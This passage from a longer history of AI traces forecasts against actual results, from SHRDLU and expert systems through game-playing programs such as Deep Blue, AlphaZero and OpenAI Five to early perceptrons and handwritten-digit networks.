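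Winograd was harsher in a 1991 interview with the historian Arthur Norberg, *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd*. He said he had worked through the famous dialogue carefully, line by line. The program would probably answer a question close to one in the dialogue, but he had never tried to make it good enough to hand to somebody else. He had been under pressure to produce something he could demonstrate. He thought AI had suffered a lot from this and compared the results to Potemkin villages, which look good from the front but have too little behind them.

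A forum post, *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias*, argues that the optimism after SHRDLU was wrong but not unreasonable, because researchers had a successful test under controlled conditions and couldn't know that the approach would fail in more general ones. This is fair to people who saw only the dialogue, but too generous to anyone who had read the proposal, which printed warnings before and after the dialogue. An afternoon of unscripted questions from someone outside the project would have been better evidence than the demonstration.

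### Lighthill, Dreyfus and Papert

In Britain, Brian Flowers, the head of the Science Research Council, asked Sir James Lighthill, a leading expert on fluid dynamics, to help the council decide which AI research to fund. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill described his survey as a lay person's view of the field after two months of reading and discussion. The council published it with comments from four other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

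Lighthill blamed combinatorial explosion for much of his disappointment with the results so far. He applied the argument to stored knowledge as well as to moves in a game. As a program acquires more facts, the number of ways to combine them grows much faster. A million statements, the limit that Minsky and Papert had suggested, would form about 500 billion pairs. Adding knowledge could therefore stall a program through the same exponential growth that knowledge was supposed to prevent.

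Minsky and Papert had partly anticipated this in 1971, when they rejected putting everything into a massive, unorganised database. They wanted some of the program's knowledge to direct the use of the rest. But nobody had yet built such a system at large scale, so Lighthill was right that the difficulty remained.

John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI laboratory, objected in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill said he had no previous acquaintance with the field and referred to many authors but no specific papers. This objection is a reason to check Lighthill's examples, but it doesn't answer his argument about combinations. British funding for AI fell sharply after Lighthill's report.

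Hubert Dreyfus had a more basic objection to micro-worlds, which he set out in 1979 in a new introduction to his book *What Computers Can't Do*. Lighthill thought that the step from small problems to large ones was too steep. Dreyfus denied that a micro-world was a small version of the large problem at all. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People understand one part of everyday life, such as bargaining, by drawing on what they know about the rest of it.
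2. A program that really understood bargaining would therefore already need most of that background.
3. The designer of a micro-world chooses a subject that needs no background.
4. So a micro-world isn't a piece of the everyday world, and joining many of them together won't produce it.

On this view, Winograd had removed the problem of background knowledge instead of reducing it to a manageable size. For example, a person could tell SHRDLU which blocks they owned, and it would then answer questions about them correctly. But Herbert Simon, no ally of Dreyfus, pointed out in 1977 that the program only checked whether an object was labeled "owned". It had no information about people being able to buy things, or about how they may mind when somebody else moves their property.

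Minsky and Papert's analysis of Janet and the ball supports the first two steps, since they found that a few lines about a trade needed knowledge of many other things. They disagreed with Dreyfus about whether people could write that knowledge down. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started a project called Cyc to do almost exactly that. By 2017 Cyc contained more than 20 million hand-written statements, over twenty times Minsky and Papert's limit, and it still couldn't use reading to learn most of what it lacked. This is strong evidence against their estimate, but not against machines acquiring background knowledge, which they later did by learning from text.

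In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (January 1968), Papert replied to Dreyfus's 1965 report and a 1967 article, before Dreyfus made his argument about micro-worlds. Papert accused him of treating the failure of one method as proof that no method could work. Dreyfus had also drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, and Papert asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do better.

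Papert also denied that early success had given way to stagnation. He argued that Dreyfus relied on papers from the field's first years and mistook technical work for lack of progress. Dreyfus had noted that MIT's robot took minutes to pick up a block and doubted that such a machine could ever play ping-pong. Papert replied that the researchers had deliberately chosen a slow electronic eye because it was easier to program. They had cut the time to a tenth while Dreyfus's article was in press, and the same robot had caught a thrown ball.

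Papert was right about the limits of Dreyfus's argument, since much larger computers did turn out to matter. But Muehlhauser, reading the 1965 report half a century later, found it largely correct about the programs of its day. Those programs depended on special conditions, and most didn't extend to harder problems. In this exchange, Dreyfus was most reliable on what existing programs could do, and Papert on what nobody had shown to be impossible.

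The full-scale version of SHRDLU's task was to understand ordinary English about everyday things and act on it. Language models have largely solved the conversational part, since they can discuss nearly any subject, but they use a different method. SHRDLU's ability didn't extend to other subjects because each would have needed its own facts, definitions and procedures. Minsky and Papert gave no date for their million statements, so the only forecast to check is Minsky's from 1967, that most of the problem of AI would be solved within a generation. The language part took about two generations.

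### MYCIN and R1

Other researchers stopped trying to join micro-worlds and looked for narrow subjects that were useful by themselves. They built *expert systems*, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge, usually written as if-then rules, to one kind of problem. An early example, Stanford's DENDRAL, worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Minsky and Papert described the knowledge in such programs as "logically deep but epistemologically narrow", meaning that the programs could carry out long chains of reasoning, but only about a very limited subject.

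MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. It had several hundred rules. According to one, if an organism was rod-shaped, gave a negative result in a standard dye test and grew without oxygen, there was suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.6, that it was *Bacteroides*. The program worked backwards from the question it had to answer, looking for rules that could settle it and then using other rules or asking the doctor to find out whether their conditions held.

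When two rules supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined their strengths, x and y, with the formula

combined strength = x + y(1 − x).

A second rule with a strength of 0.4 would raise the evidence for *Bacteroides* from 0.6 to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. These numbers came from specialists' judgement and weren't true probabilities.

Victor Yu and colleagues published a blinded evaluation of MYCIN in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a doctor training in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each recommended drugs for every case, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight meningitis experts from other institutions then judged every recommendation without knowing its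 source, which gave each prescriber 80 ratings.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings out of 80 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 65% |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 | 62.5% |
| Doctor training in infectious diseases | 48 | 60% |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 57.5% |
| Resident | 36 | 45% |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 | 42.5% |
| Medical student | 24 | 30% |

A lead of two ratings is too small to show that MYCIN was better than the best specialist. The experts also disagreed a lot, since no one's prescriptions satisfied them much more than 60% of the time. But the evaluation was much better evidence than SHRDLU's dialogue. An outsider had picked the cases, the judges couldn't favour either side, and the program did about as well as specialists at a task that mattered.

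The result applied only to the infections MYCIN's rules covered. McCarthy gave an example in a 1984 essay, *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*. If a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of dehydration first. MYCIN's rules did not cover what happens to a patient over time, and the doctor had to supply whatever they left out.

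Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine use, partly because a consultation could take half an hour of typing. But its developers removed the medical knowledge, kept the part of the program that applied the rules, and called it EMYCIN. They used it to build PUFF, which interpreted lung tests at a San Francisco hospital. The reasoning method worked on the new subject, but people had to write new rules because MYCIN's knowledge of infections was no help there.

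R1 was a bigger practical success. Digital Equipment Corporation sold its VAX computers with so many options that staff had to check each order for missing parts and work out how everything fitted together. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote R1 to do this, and Digital began using it in 1980 under the name XCON. Its rules determined the next step at almost every point, so it rarely had to go back and try something else. For this one task, specialist knowledge had prevented the combinatorial explosion. By 1986 Digital estimated that the program was saving 40 million dollars a year.

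Keeping R1 useful took more and more work. It had roughly 750 rules in 1980 and about 6,200 by 1987, when Digital's staff were changing around half of them every year. The extra rules let R1 configure more of the company's products but didn't help it do anything else.

### The Fifth Generation and the 1984 panel

Expert systems encouraged a much larger forecast. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to create a "fifth generation" of computers, built for logical reasoning instead of arithmetic. The planners hoped for machines that could converse with people, draw on large stores of knowledge, and translate with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy. The announcement alarmed other governments. The United States began its Strategic Computing programme in 1983, and Britain resumed funding AI research ten years after the Lighthill report.

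The Japanese project relied heavily on what Minsky and Papert called power. It aimed for computers with many processors that could make at least 100 million logical inferences a second, about a thousand times as many as existing machines. Faster inference would help a program that already had the right facts and rules, but it wouldn't supply missing ones. R1 and MYCIN had shown how much work it took to write the rules for even one narrow task.

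By 1992 the project had spent about 400 million dollars and built working parallel computers with hundreds of processors, but it hadn't produced machines that could converse or translate as planned. Ordinary workstations had become so fast and cheap that few customers wanted special hardware for logic. The ministry offered the project's software to anyone for free.

As early as 1984, a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI" at the meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence discussed whether expectations had grown too high. The panel included John McDermott, who wrote R1, and Drew McDermott of Yale (no relation). Drew McDermott described a worst case for the next five years, in which Strategic Computing would collapse because its driverless vehicles didn't work, the Fifth Generation project and start-up companies would fail, and researchers would rename their projects to avoid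 any connection with AI. He said some people were calling this scenario an "AI winter".

Much of McDermott's scenario happened nearly on time. The market for computers specialised in AI languages collapsed in 1987, many of the companies closed, and the American defence agency cut its AI spending soon afterwards. McDermott hadn't offered the scenario as a prediction, but it was closer to what happened than the official plans were. The panel could reach it by comparing what investors and governments expected with what the programs could do, without foreseeing any technical result.

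The answers to the four questions differ between the tasks expert systems performed and the hopes people based on them. MYCIN and R1 already worked on real cases, so choosing drugs for meningitis and configuring a VAX had no full-size version left to solve. The wider goals, such as a program that could discuss almost any illness, came within reach only in the 2020s, with language models that learned from text. EMYCIN shows that the rule-applying software could be reused for other subjects, but competence in one subject never produced competence in the next. The Fifth Generation's planners expected good general machine translation by about 1991, and it became routine roughly 25 years after that.

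## Board games, quiz shows and video games, 1959 to 2019

Builders of expert systems had to write down everything their programs knew. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had been trying since the early 1950s to get a computer to learn instead. He used checkers because a game leaves out many of the complications of everyday problems. Researchers kept using games for the next sixty years. Game results are unusually easy to judge, since anyone can count wins, but people disagreed about what a win implied about anything outside the game.

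### Samuel's checkers program

In 1959 Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described a program that looked a few moves ahead and gave each position it reached a score:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each f is a feature of the position, such as one side's lead in pieces, and each w is the weight given to that feature. The program chose the move that led to the best score, assuming the opponent would always make the most damaging reply.

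The program learned in two ways. The first was to store positions with their scores. Each stored score already reflected a three-move search, so when a later three-move search ended at a stored position, the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. The second was to have one copy of the program, Alpha, adjust its weights while playing another copy, Beta, whose weights stayed fixed until Alpha had beaten it. After 28 games the program was close to "a better-than-average player", though it still couldn't win an ending with two kings against one.

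Samuel predicted only that such learning schemes might eventually be economical for real problems. Publicity for his checkers program was less careful. In 1962 the program won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM called a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's best players. Jonathan Schaeffer, who later wrote a much stronger checkers program, reviewed the story in a book quoted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. He noted that Nealey didn't win the state title until 1966 and that both sides made bad mistakes in the game. In a rematch of six games by mail, the program lost one and drew five. In 1966 it played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight.

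Many people nevertheless came to believe that computers had mastered checkers. In 1965 Richard Bellman, who had called Simon and Newell's predictions irresponsible, thought it "safe to predict" that checkers would be completely decidable within ten years. In 1992 Schaeffer asked an official at a Canadian funding agency why it had turned down his application for checkers research the year before. The man replied, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?" Schaeffer's program Chinook won the world title in 1994, but his team at the University of Alberta didn't announce that the game had been solved until April 2007, 42 years after Bellman's prediction. Checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly.

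Samuel didn't believe it himself. In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he wrote that his hopes for an improved learning method "were never realized", because even players below master strength had found the program's weak spots and steered it towards them. His best long-range forecast was about neural networks, which he had decided not to use. In 1959 he expected them to lead to general-purpose learning machines, but only once people could build far larger networks.

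### Chess and computing power

Chess programs also looked ahead and scored positions. From the 1970s, their strength depended mostly on how many *plies* they looked ahead, where a ply is one move by one side. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) reports that each extra ply multiplied the number of positions by about 38. *Alpha-beta pruning*, which skips a line of play once it is clearly worse than one already found, cut that factor to about six. Each extra ply added roughly 200 points to a program's rating.

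Chess ratings measure relative strength. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, that player should score

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the available points, which is 76% for a lead of 200. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had measured the gain per ply by making his program Belle play against itself at different depths. As Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, recounts, a follow-up experiment found that the gains shrank beyond seven plies.

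Hsu and his colleagues built Deep Thought, the first machine to beat a grandmaster in a regular tournament. It searched 750,000 positions a second and had a rating of about 2600. They planned a successor that would search a billion positions a second, about 1,300 times as many. If each extra ply multiplies the search by six, that is enough for four more plies (6⁴ = 1,296). At 200 rating points a ply, the successor should have reached 3400. They predicted that it would beat the world champion, "perhaps as soon as 1992".

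Hans Berliner, who worked on chess at the same university, drew the opposite conclusion from his own experiments. He and his colleagues wrote that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not reach world championship level "in any foreseeable time". Garry Kasparov, the world champion, also underestimated computers. In January 1988 he said there was "no way" a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, but Deep Thought did it ten months later. But David Levy, another strong player, bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet.

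Deep Blue, which grew out of Deep Thought, lost to Kasparov in 1996 and beat him by 3½ to 2½ in 1997. It searched about 200 million positions a second, which under the old rule would give it a rating of about 3200. Regan's analysis of its moves in the 1997 match gives a rating of about 2850, plus or minus 190. The Deep Thought team's prediction was five years too early, though far closer than Simon's in 1957. It was wrong partly because their machine was late and slower than planned, and partly because searching deeper no longer helped as much.

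A cruder method, extending the programs' past ratings in a straight line, would have done better. Programs played at the level of an average tournament player, about 1500, in 1966. They passed 2000 in 1979 and 2200 in 1983, and Deep Thought's official rating in 1990 was 2552. A straight line from 1979 to 1990 rises by 50 points a year and reaches Kasparov's record rating, about 2900 on the scale Hsu's team used, in 1997. A line starting in 1966 reaches it in 1998. These dates are so close partly by luck, since the 1997 result could easily have gone the other way, but anyone with these ratings in 1990 could have worked out roughly when the machines would win.

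The ratings measured only chess ability. Hsu and his colleagues quoted Goethe's description of the game as "the touchstone of the intellect", and noted that many people thought a successful machine would prove either that computers could model thinking or that chess didn't involve any. Deep Blue's success came closer to proving the second. Its methods didn't even carry over to other board games that people play with the same kind of effort. John McCarthy called the ideas that work for chess "inadequate for go", in a remark reproduced on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page.

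The roboticist Hans Moravec made a bolder forecast from the same result. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, put Deep Blue at about 3% of human processing power on his scale for comparing brains with computers. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply 3% of his brain's power to chess, and concluded that machines would begin to match people at more common skills as general-purpose computers grew faster. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected cheap machines with enough power in the 2020s. His date looks good now, but chess did little to support it, because nobody had measured how much of his brain Kasparov used for the game, and 1% or 10% would have seemed just as plausible.

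### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, went back to Samuel's idea of learning from play, but with a neural network in place of the weighted list of features. His backgammon program, TD-Gammon (1992), estimated the chance of winning from each position. After every move it corrected the previous estimate a little:

new estimate = old estimate + a × (next estimate − old estimate)

The number a sets the size of the correction. If a is 0.1 and the program estimates a 50% chance of winning, then 60% at the next position, it raises the first estimate to 51%. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. Over many games, the results affect the estimates for earlier and earlier positions. This method is called *temporal-difference learning*, the "TD" in the name.

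The network started with random weights and played both sides. A 1993 version trained on 1.5 million games lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over 40 games. Experts changed how they played some opening rolls after studying the program's choices.

Researchers soon tried the method on chess and Go, with much weaker results. Sebastian Thrun's NeuroChess (1995) won only a small share of its games against an ordinary chess program. KnightCap, by Jonathan Baxter and colleagues, raised its rating from 1650 to 2150 in three days, but it started with sensible piece values and learned by playing humans on the internet, which worked better than self-play.

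Backgammon suits self-play for several reasons:

- The dice push the game into new positions, so a program can't keep repeating the same few lines.
- Even random moves eventually finish a game, so a beginner gets a result to learn from.
- A small change in the position usually makes a small change in the chance of winning. In chess, moving one pawn by a square can turn a win into a loss.
- With 21 different rolls and about 20 ways to play each, looking far ahead is hopeless for people too, so good judgement of the current position is nearly enough.

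Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair later trained a reasonable backgammon player by making random changes to a network and keeping those that won. The success of such a crude method suggests that TD-Gammon worked largely because backgammon suited this kind of training, so its success was weak evidence that temporal-difference learning would work on harder games.

TD-Gammon was still an early signal. After Simon's death in 2001, Berliner wrote that it showed what neural networks could do, and that the same thing "would have been much harder" in chess. Since brute force had already won, he doubted that anyone would try to make a program play chess in the human style. He was right about the difficulty but too pessimistic about whether people would bother. Sixteen years later, a program that taught itself chess was the strongest in the world.

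### Watson

In February 2011 IBM's Watson played the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* against its two most successful contestants, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600.

For each clue, Watson searched a large store of text and produced many possible answers. Dozens of programs then scored each answer, for example by checking whether it was the right type of thing or whether dates agreed. Watson combined these into a single confidence score, using weights learned from thousands of old clues with known answers, and pressed the buzzer only if the score was high enough. Its weaknesses showed in a final round on US cities, where it had to answer whatever its confidence and wrote "Toronto" followed by a row of question marks.

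IBM presented the win as a step towards medicine. Within days it announced a partnership to bring the technology to doctors, with the first products due in 18 to 24 months. Products appeared roughly on schedule but didn't do what people had hoped. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson system to advise on cancer treatment and shelved the project before it reached routine care. In 2018 the news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations from a different Watson cancer product. IBM sold most of its health data business in 2022.

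Watson had several advantages on *Jeopardy!* that it lacked in cancer care. Every clue had one short, agreed answer, and most answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. Watson could learn from plenty of old clues, and there was no penalty for staying silent. A doctor choosing a treatment works from messy records, may wait years for the outcome, and can't look up the right answer afterwards. Even specialists often disagree about the best treatment, as the MYCIN evaluation had shown thirty years earlier. Doctors now have AI systems that answer a wide range of medical questions, but these are language models, which owe little to Watson's design.

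### Atari games

In 2013 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind, a London company, combined Tesauro's kind of learning with a much larger network and applied it to old Atari video games. The program received only the pixels on the screen and the score. It learned to estimate how many points would follow each position of the joystick. It stored past moments of play and trained on random samples of them, so that it wouldn't learn only from the latest ones.

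The 2015 version of DeepMind's Atari program, using the same settings for every game, reached at least three quarters of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games. It scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to climb ladders, jump over a skull and fetch a key before getting any points. In *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI*, John Langford, a researcher at Microsoft, judged the Atari results "obviously unimpressive" on about a quarter of the games. He suspected that the program explored only by trying random actions near what it already did, so it could learn only where rewards came quickly or lay along an easy path. It took DeepMind until 2020 to build an agent that beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of a larger set.

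The researchers had a general learning method, but they trained a new network for every game, and what each network learned was fragile. In 2017 Ken Kansky and colleagues took a related program that played *Breakout* very well and moved the paddle slightly up the screen. A person would hardly notice the change, but the program could no longer play properly. Although high scores on dozens of games were good evidence that the learning method was general, they were therefore poor evidence that any trained program understood its game.

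### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

A Go player chooses from around 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody had found a simple way to score a position partway through a game. According to the University of Alberta's *computer go*, top professionals before AlphaGo still beat the best programs after giving them three extra stones at the start. One player quoted in Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* called Go "the last refuge of human intelligence". In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the leading programs, guessed that beating a top player without a handicap might take another ten years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0 in 2015, Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, and Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in 2017.

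AlphaGo first learned from human games and then improved by playing itself. Its successor AlphaZero used only the rules and self-play. Both used a neural network to guide *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores promising lines of play far more deeply than others. At each position, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average result so far, P is the network's initial rating of the move, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, and c is a constant. The second term is large for moves that the network rates highly but the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks each time the search tries the move.

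Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + a small penalty on large weights.

The first part compares the network's predicted result, v, with the actual result, z. The second compares its move probabilities, p, with how often the search chose each move, π. Because the search looks further ahead than the network alone, its choices are usually better. Training the network to copy them improves it, which in turn improves the next search.

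Each match had 100 games:

| Game | AlphaZero's opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish after four hours of training on more than 5,000 specialised chips. It examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Chess programmers objected that Stockfish had played with too little memory and an unusual time limit. DeepMind ran a longer match for the version of the paper published in 2018. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost six and drew the rest.

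After AlphaGo's success, Langford wrote that tree search was known to work unusually well in Go, so it was unclear whether AlphaGo's method would extend to other board games. AlphaZero showed within two years that it did. But skill at one game didn't transfer to another. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

### What made the games learnable

Langford's larger complaint was about a claim on the website Slashdot that, after AlphaGo, "we don't need any big new breakthroughs to get to true AI". This was an almost pure example of the first-step fallacy, and he replied that mastering Go was "quite far from everything".

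Samuel had explained much of the reason in 1959, when he listed what makes an activity suitable for studying machine learning. The activity needs a definite goal, at least one intermediate sign of progress, and definite rules that the programmer knows. He added that many economically important problems don't have such rules. He also wanted an activity that people understood well enough to judge how much the machine had learned.

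In Go, both players see the whole board, a move always has the same effect, and a computer can play millions of games and score each one without error. Silver and colleagues noted that Go's rules also suit the network they used, because the rules are the same everywhere on the board and don't change when someone rotates it. They thought chess and shogi suited the network less well, but AlphaZero mastered both, so the fit with the network mattered less than exact rules and automatic scoring.

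No such simulator exists for robots or office work. According to Caches to Caches' *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (2018), programs of the time could predict only a few believable frames of video, while a robot that planned as AlphaZero does would need to predict every likely future for hundreds of frames. *Quanta* magazine reported the same year that researchers were struggling to apply self-taught game programs outside games.

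### OpenAI Five

Video games for teams came closer to those conditions. In *Dota 2*, two teams of five fight over a large map, most of it hidden from each side. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared it with the older games:

| | Chess | Go | *Dota 2* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions in a game | 80 | 150 | about 20,000 |
| Options at each decision | about 35 | about 250 | 8,000 to 80,000 |
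| Values describing what the player sees | about 1,000 | about 6,000 | about 16,000 |

OpenAI's program for the game, OpenAI Five, used no tree search. Five copies of one network each controlled one character, or hero. The network played 80% of its training games against itself and the rest against older versions. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusted the network to make choices that led to higher rewards more likely. The network earned rewards for winning and for smaller signs of progress, such as collecting resources, which were similar to the piece count in Samuel's checkers program.

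After ten months of training, the program beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0 in April 2019. OpenAI then let the public play against it, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. OpenAI counted 3,140 games that people abandoned as wins, but the program also won 99% of the rest. It lost 42 games, to 29 different teams.

The match used a smaller version of *Dota 2*. Players could choose among 17 heroes instead of the usual 117, the rules left out a few items, and people had written fixed instructions for some choices, such as what to buy. OpenAI ended the public games without training a version for all 117 heroes. Berner and colleagues forecast that their methods could solve any contest between two teams that a computer can simulate in hundreds of thousands of copies at once. The forecast is careful because it includes the condition that Samuel had worried about, but very few jobs meet that condition.

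### Self-play and search after the games

Some people took the games more seriously than Langford did, and saw Go as only a convenient place to develop the general techniques of search, self-play and learning from results. Modern Descartes' *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* (2025) argues that Go is hard in many of the same ways as theorem proving or building digital assistants, since all have vague specifications and a huge number of possible solutions. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, the host calls AlphaGo "the cleanest worked example of the primitives of intelligence".

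In 2022 OpenAI trained the language models that led to ChatGPT with proximal policy optimization, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, using people's preferences in place of a game score. From 2024, companies trained language models by reinforcement learning on *verifiable tasks*, whose results a computer can check quickly and automatically. The model writes many solutions to a programming or mathematics problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This has worked very well, so learning from results did turn out to be a general ingredient.

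Search and self-play have carried over less directly. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried tree search for its R1 model and reported in January 2025 that it didn't work well, because a model has far more ways to continue a text than a player has moves, and half-finished answers are hard to judge. Learning without tree search is wasteful. According to the podcast, AlphaGo's search suggested a better choice at every move, while a language model may produce 100,000 pieces of text and then learn only whether the final answer was right. The researcher Andrej Karpathy's view is similarly mixed. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* summarizes it as reinforcement learning being terrible, but everything else being much worse.

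The claim on Slashdot failed for another reason. AlphaZero started from random play, but a language model that started from random text would almost never solve a problem, so there would be almost nothing to reward. Language models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing. In 2016 nobody had shown that this would supply the missing knowledge, and wins at Go could not have shown it. Reinforcement learning did turn out to matter outside games, as the optimists had predicted, but they mistakenly thought that nothing else was missing.

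### Jones's experiments with Hex

Most of these cases compare one game with a very different task, but *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) compares the same game, Hex, on boards of different sizes. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces, each trying to connect their own two sides of the board, and the rules are the same at any board size.

Andy Jones trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying the size of the network and the length of training. For each board he recorded the best rating that any given amount of computing had achieved, with perfect play set at zero. Between random play and perfect play, the results fitted a simple formula:

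rating = 510 × log₁₀(computing) − 430 × (board width) − 4,400

Ten times as much computing adds about 510 points, and each extra row subtracts about 430. Keeping the same standard on a board one row wider therefore takes 10^(430/510), or about seven, times as much computing. Going from 3×3 to 9×9 takes about 7⁶, or nearly 118,000, times as much. This is a combinatorial explosion, but the growth is steady enough for a researcher to measure in advance and plan for.

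Jones then fitted the formula to the small boards alone, and it predicted the larger ones well. The error fell exponentially as he added more small boards to the fit. He found no sudden jump at any size, though he had half expected one where a program might discover a key insight. At the same rate, an 11×11 board would take 49 times as much computing as a 9×9 one, or about six days instead of three hours on the graphics chip he used.

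He cautioned that such smooth behaviour might be peculiar to Hex, which has very simple rules. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports a similar relation between computing and strength in Connect Four and Pentago, but this supports only the part of his result about computing, not the part about board size.

Dostert's forecast in 1954 also depended on how fast the work would grow with the problem, but he guessed the rate from a single demonstration. Jones measured it at several sizes and checked it on boards he had left out. His problem was also easier to extrapolate, because a wider Hex board presents more of the same difficulty, while going from 250 words of Russian to 20,000 introduced new kinds of difficulty, such as sentences whose translation depends on knowing how big a playpen is.

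## Neural networks from simple patterns to driverless cars, 1958 to 2026

The neural networks in AlphaZero and OpenAI Five descend from a program that learned to tell whether a card was marked on the left or the right. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated it on an IBM computer in July 1958, and it learned the task after about 50 tries. Rosenblatt was right that machines could learn to recognize images by adjusting the connections in a network, but they did not do it well for another fifty years.

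### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Rosenblatt called his design the *perceptron* and soon built it as a machine, the Mark I, which Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes as a room-size grid of 400 light sensors. The sensors fed 512 units through fixed, mostly random wires, and these units fed eight outputs. An output switched on if

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + … ≥ θ

Each v is 1 if that unit is active and 0 if it isn't, each w is the weight of its connection, and θ is a threshold. When an output was wrongly off, the machine slightly raised the weights of the active units, and when it was wrongly on, the machine lowered them. Rosenblatt proved in 1960 that if any set of weights sorts the patterns correctly, this procedure will find one in a finite number of steps.

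The theorem did not show which patterns a perceptron could sort. The machine compared patterns by how much they overlapped on its sensors, not by their shape. By this measure, a triangle in one corner had little in common with the same triangle in another.

The *New York Times* reported in 1958 that the Navy, which funded the work, expected the perceptron to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Later perceptrons would recognise people, call out their names and instantly translate speech. One that could read and write would be ready in about a year and cost $100,000. Some of these claims came from Rosenblatt himself. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes him on brains that could "reproduce themselves on an assembly line" and be conscious. Neural networks now recognise faces and translate speech,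 so those forecasts were correct, but more than half a century too early.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed the design in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Their best-known example is *exclusive-or*, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. For the output to come on with either input alone, each input's weight must reach a threshold above zero (w₁ ≥ θ and w₂ ≥ θ). Both inputs together then reach at least 2θ, so the output also comes on when it should stay off. They also proved that if each unit is connected to only a few sensors, a perceptron can't determine whether a large figure is in one piece.

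A network with a second layer of adjustable connections can compute exclusive-or. Researchers already knew this in 1969, but nobody had a good way to train one. Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would be "sterile", and in a new edition in 1988 they still predicted that networks trained by gradual correction would fail to scale up. That prediction was wrong, although their proofs were correct. Like Bar-Hillel on translation, they had explained why existing machines failed and then assumed too much about later ones.

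### Handwritten digits

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised *backpropagation*, a practical way to train neural networks with several layers. It works backwards from the error at the output, calculating for each weight whether raising it would increase or reduce the error.

Yann LeCun, at Bell Laboratories, used backpropagation to train a *convolutional* network, which looks for the same small features, such as strokes and corners, all over an image. This largely solved the perceptron's problem with patterns that changed position. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) reported an error rate of 1% on digits from American postal codes, after the network had rejected about 9% of them as too unclear. The training set had 7,291 handwritten digits and 2,549 printed ones. Postal Service contractors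 had already found the codes on the envelopes and separated the digits, and the paper describes some of these steps as very hard.

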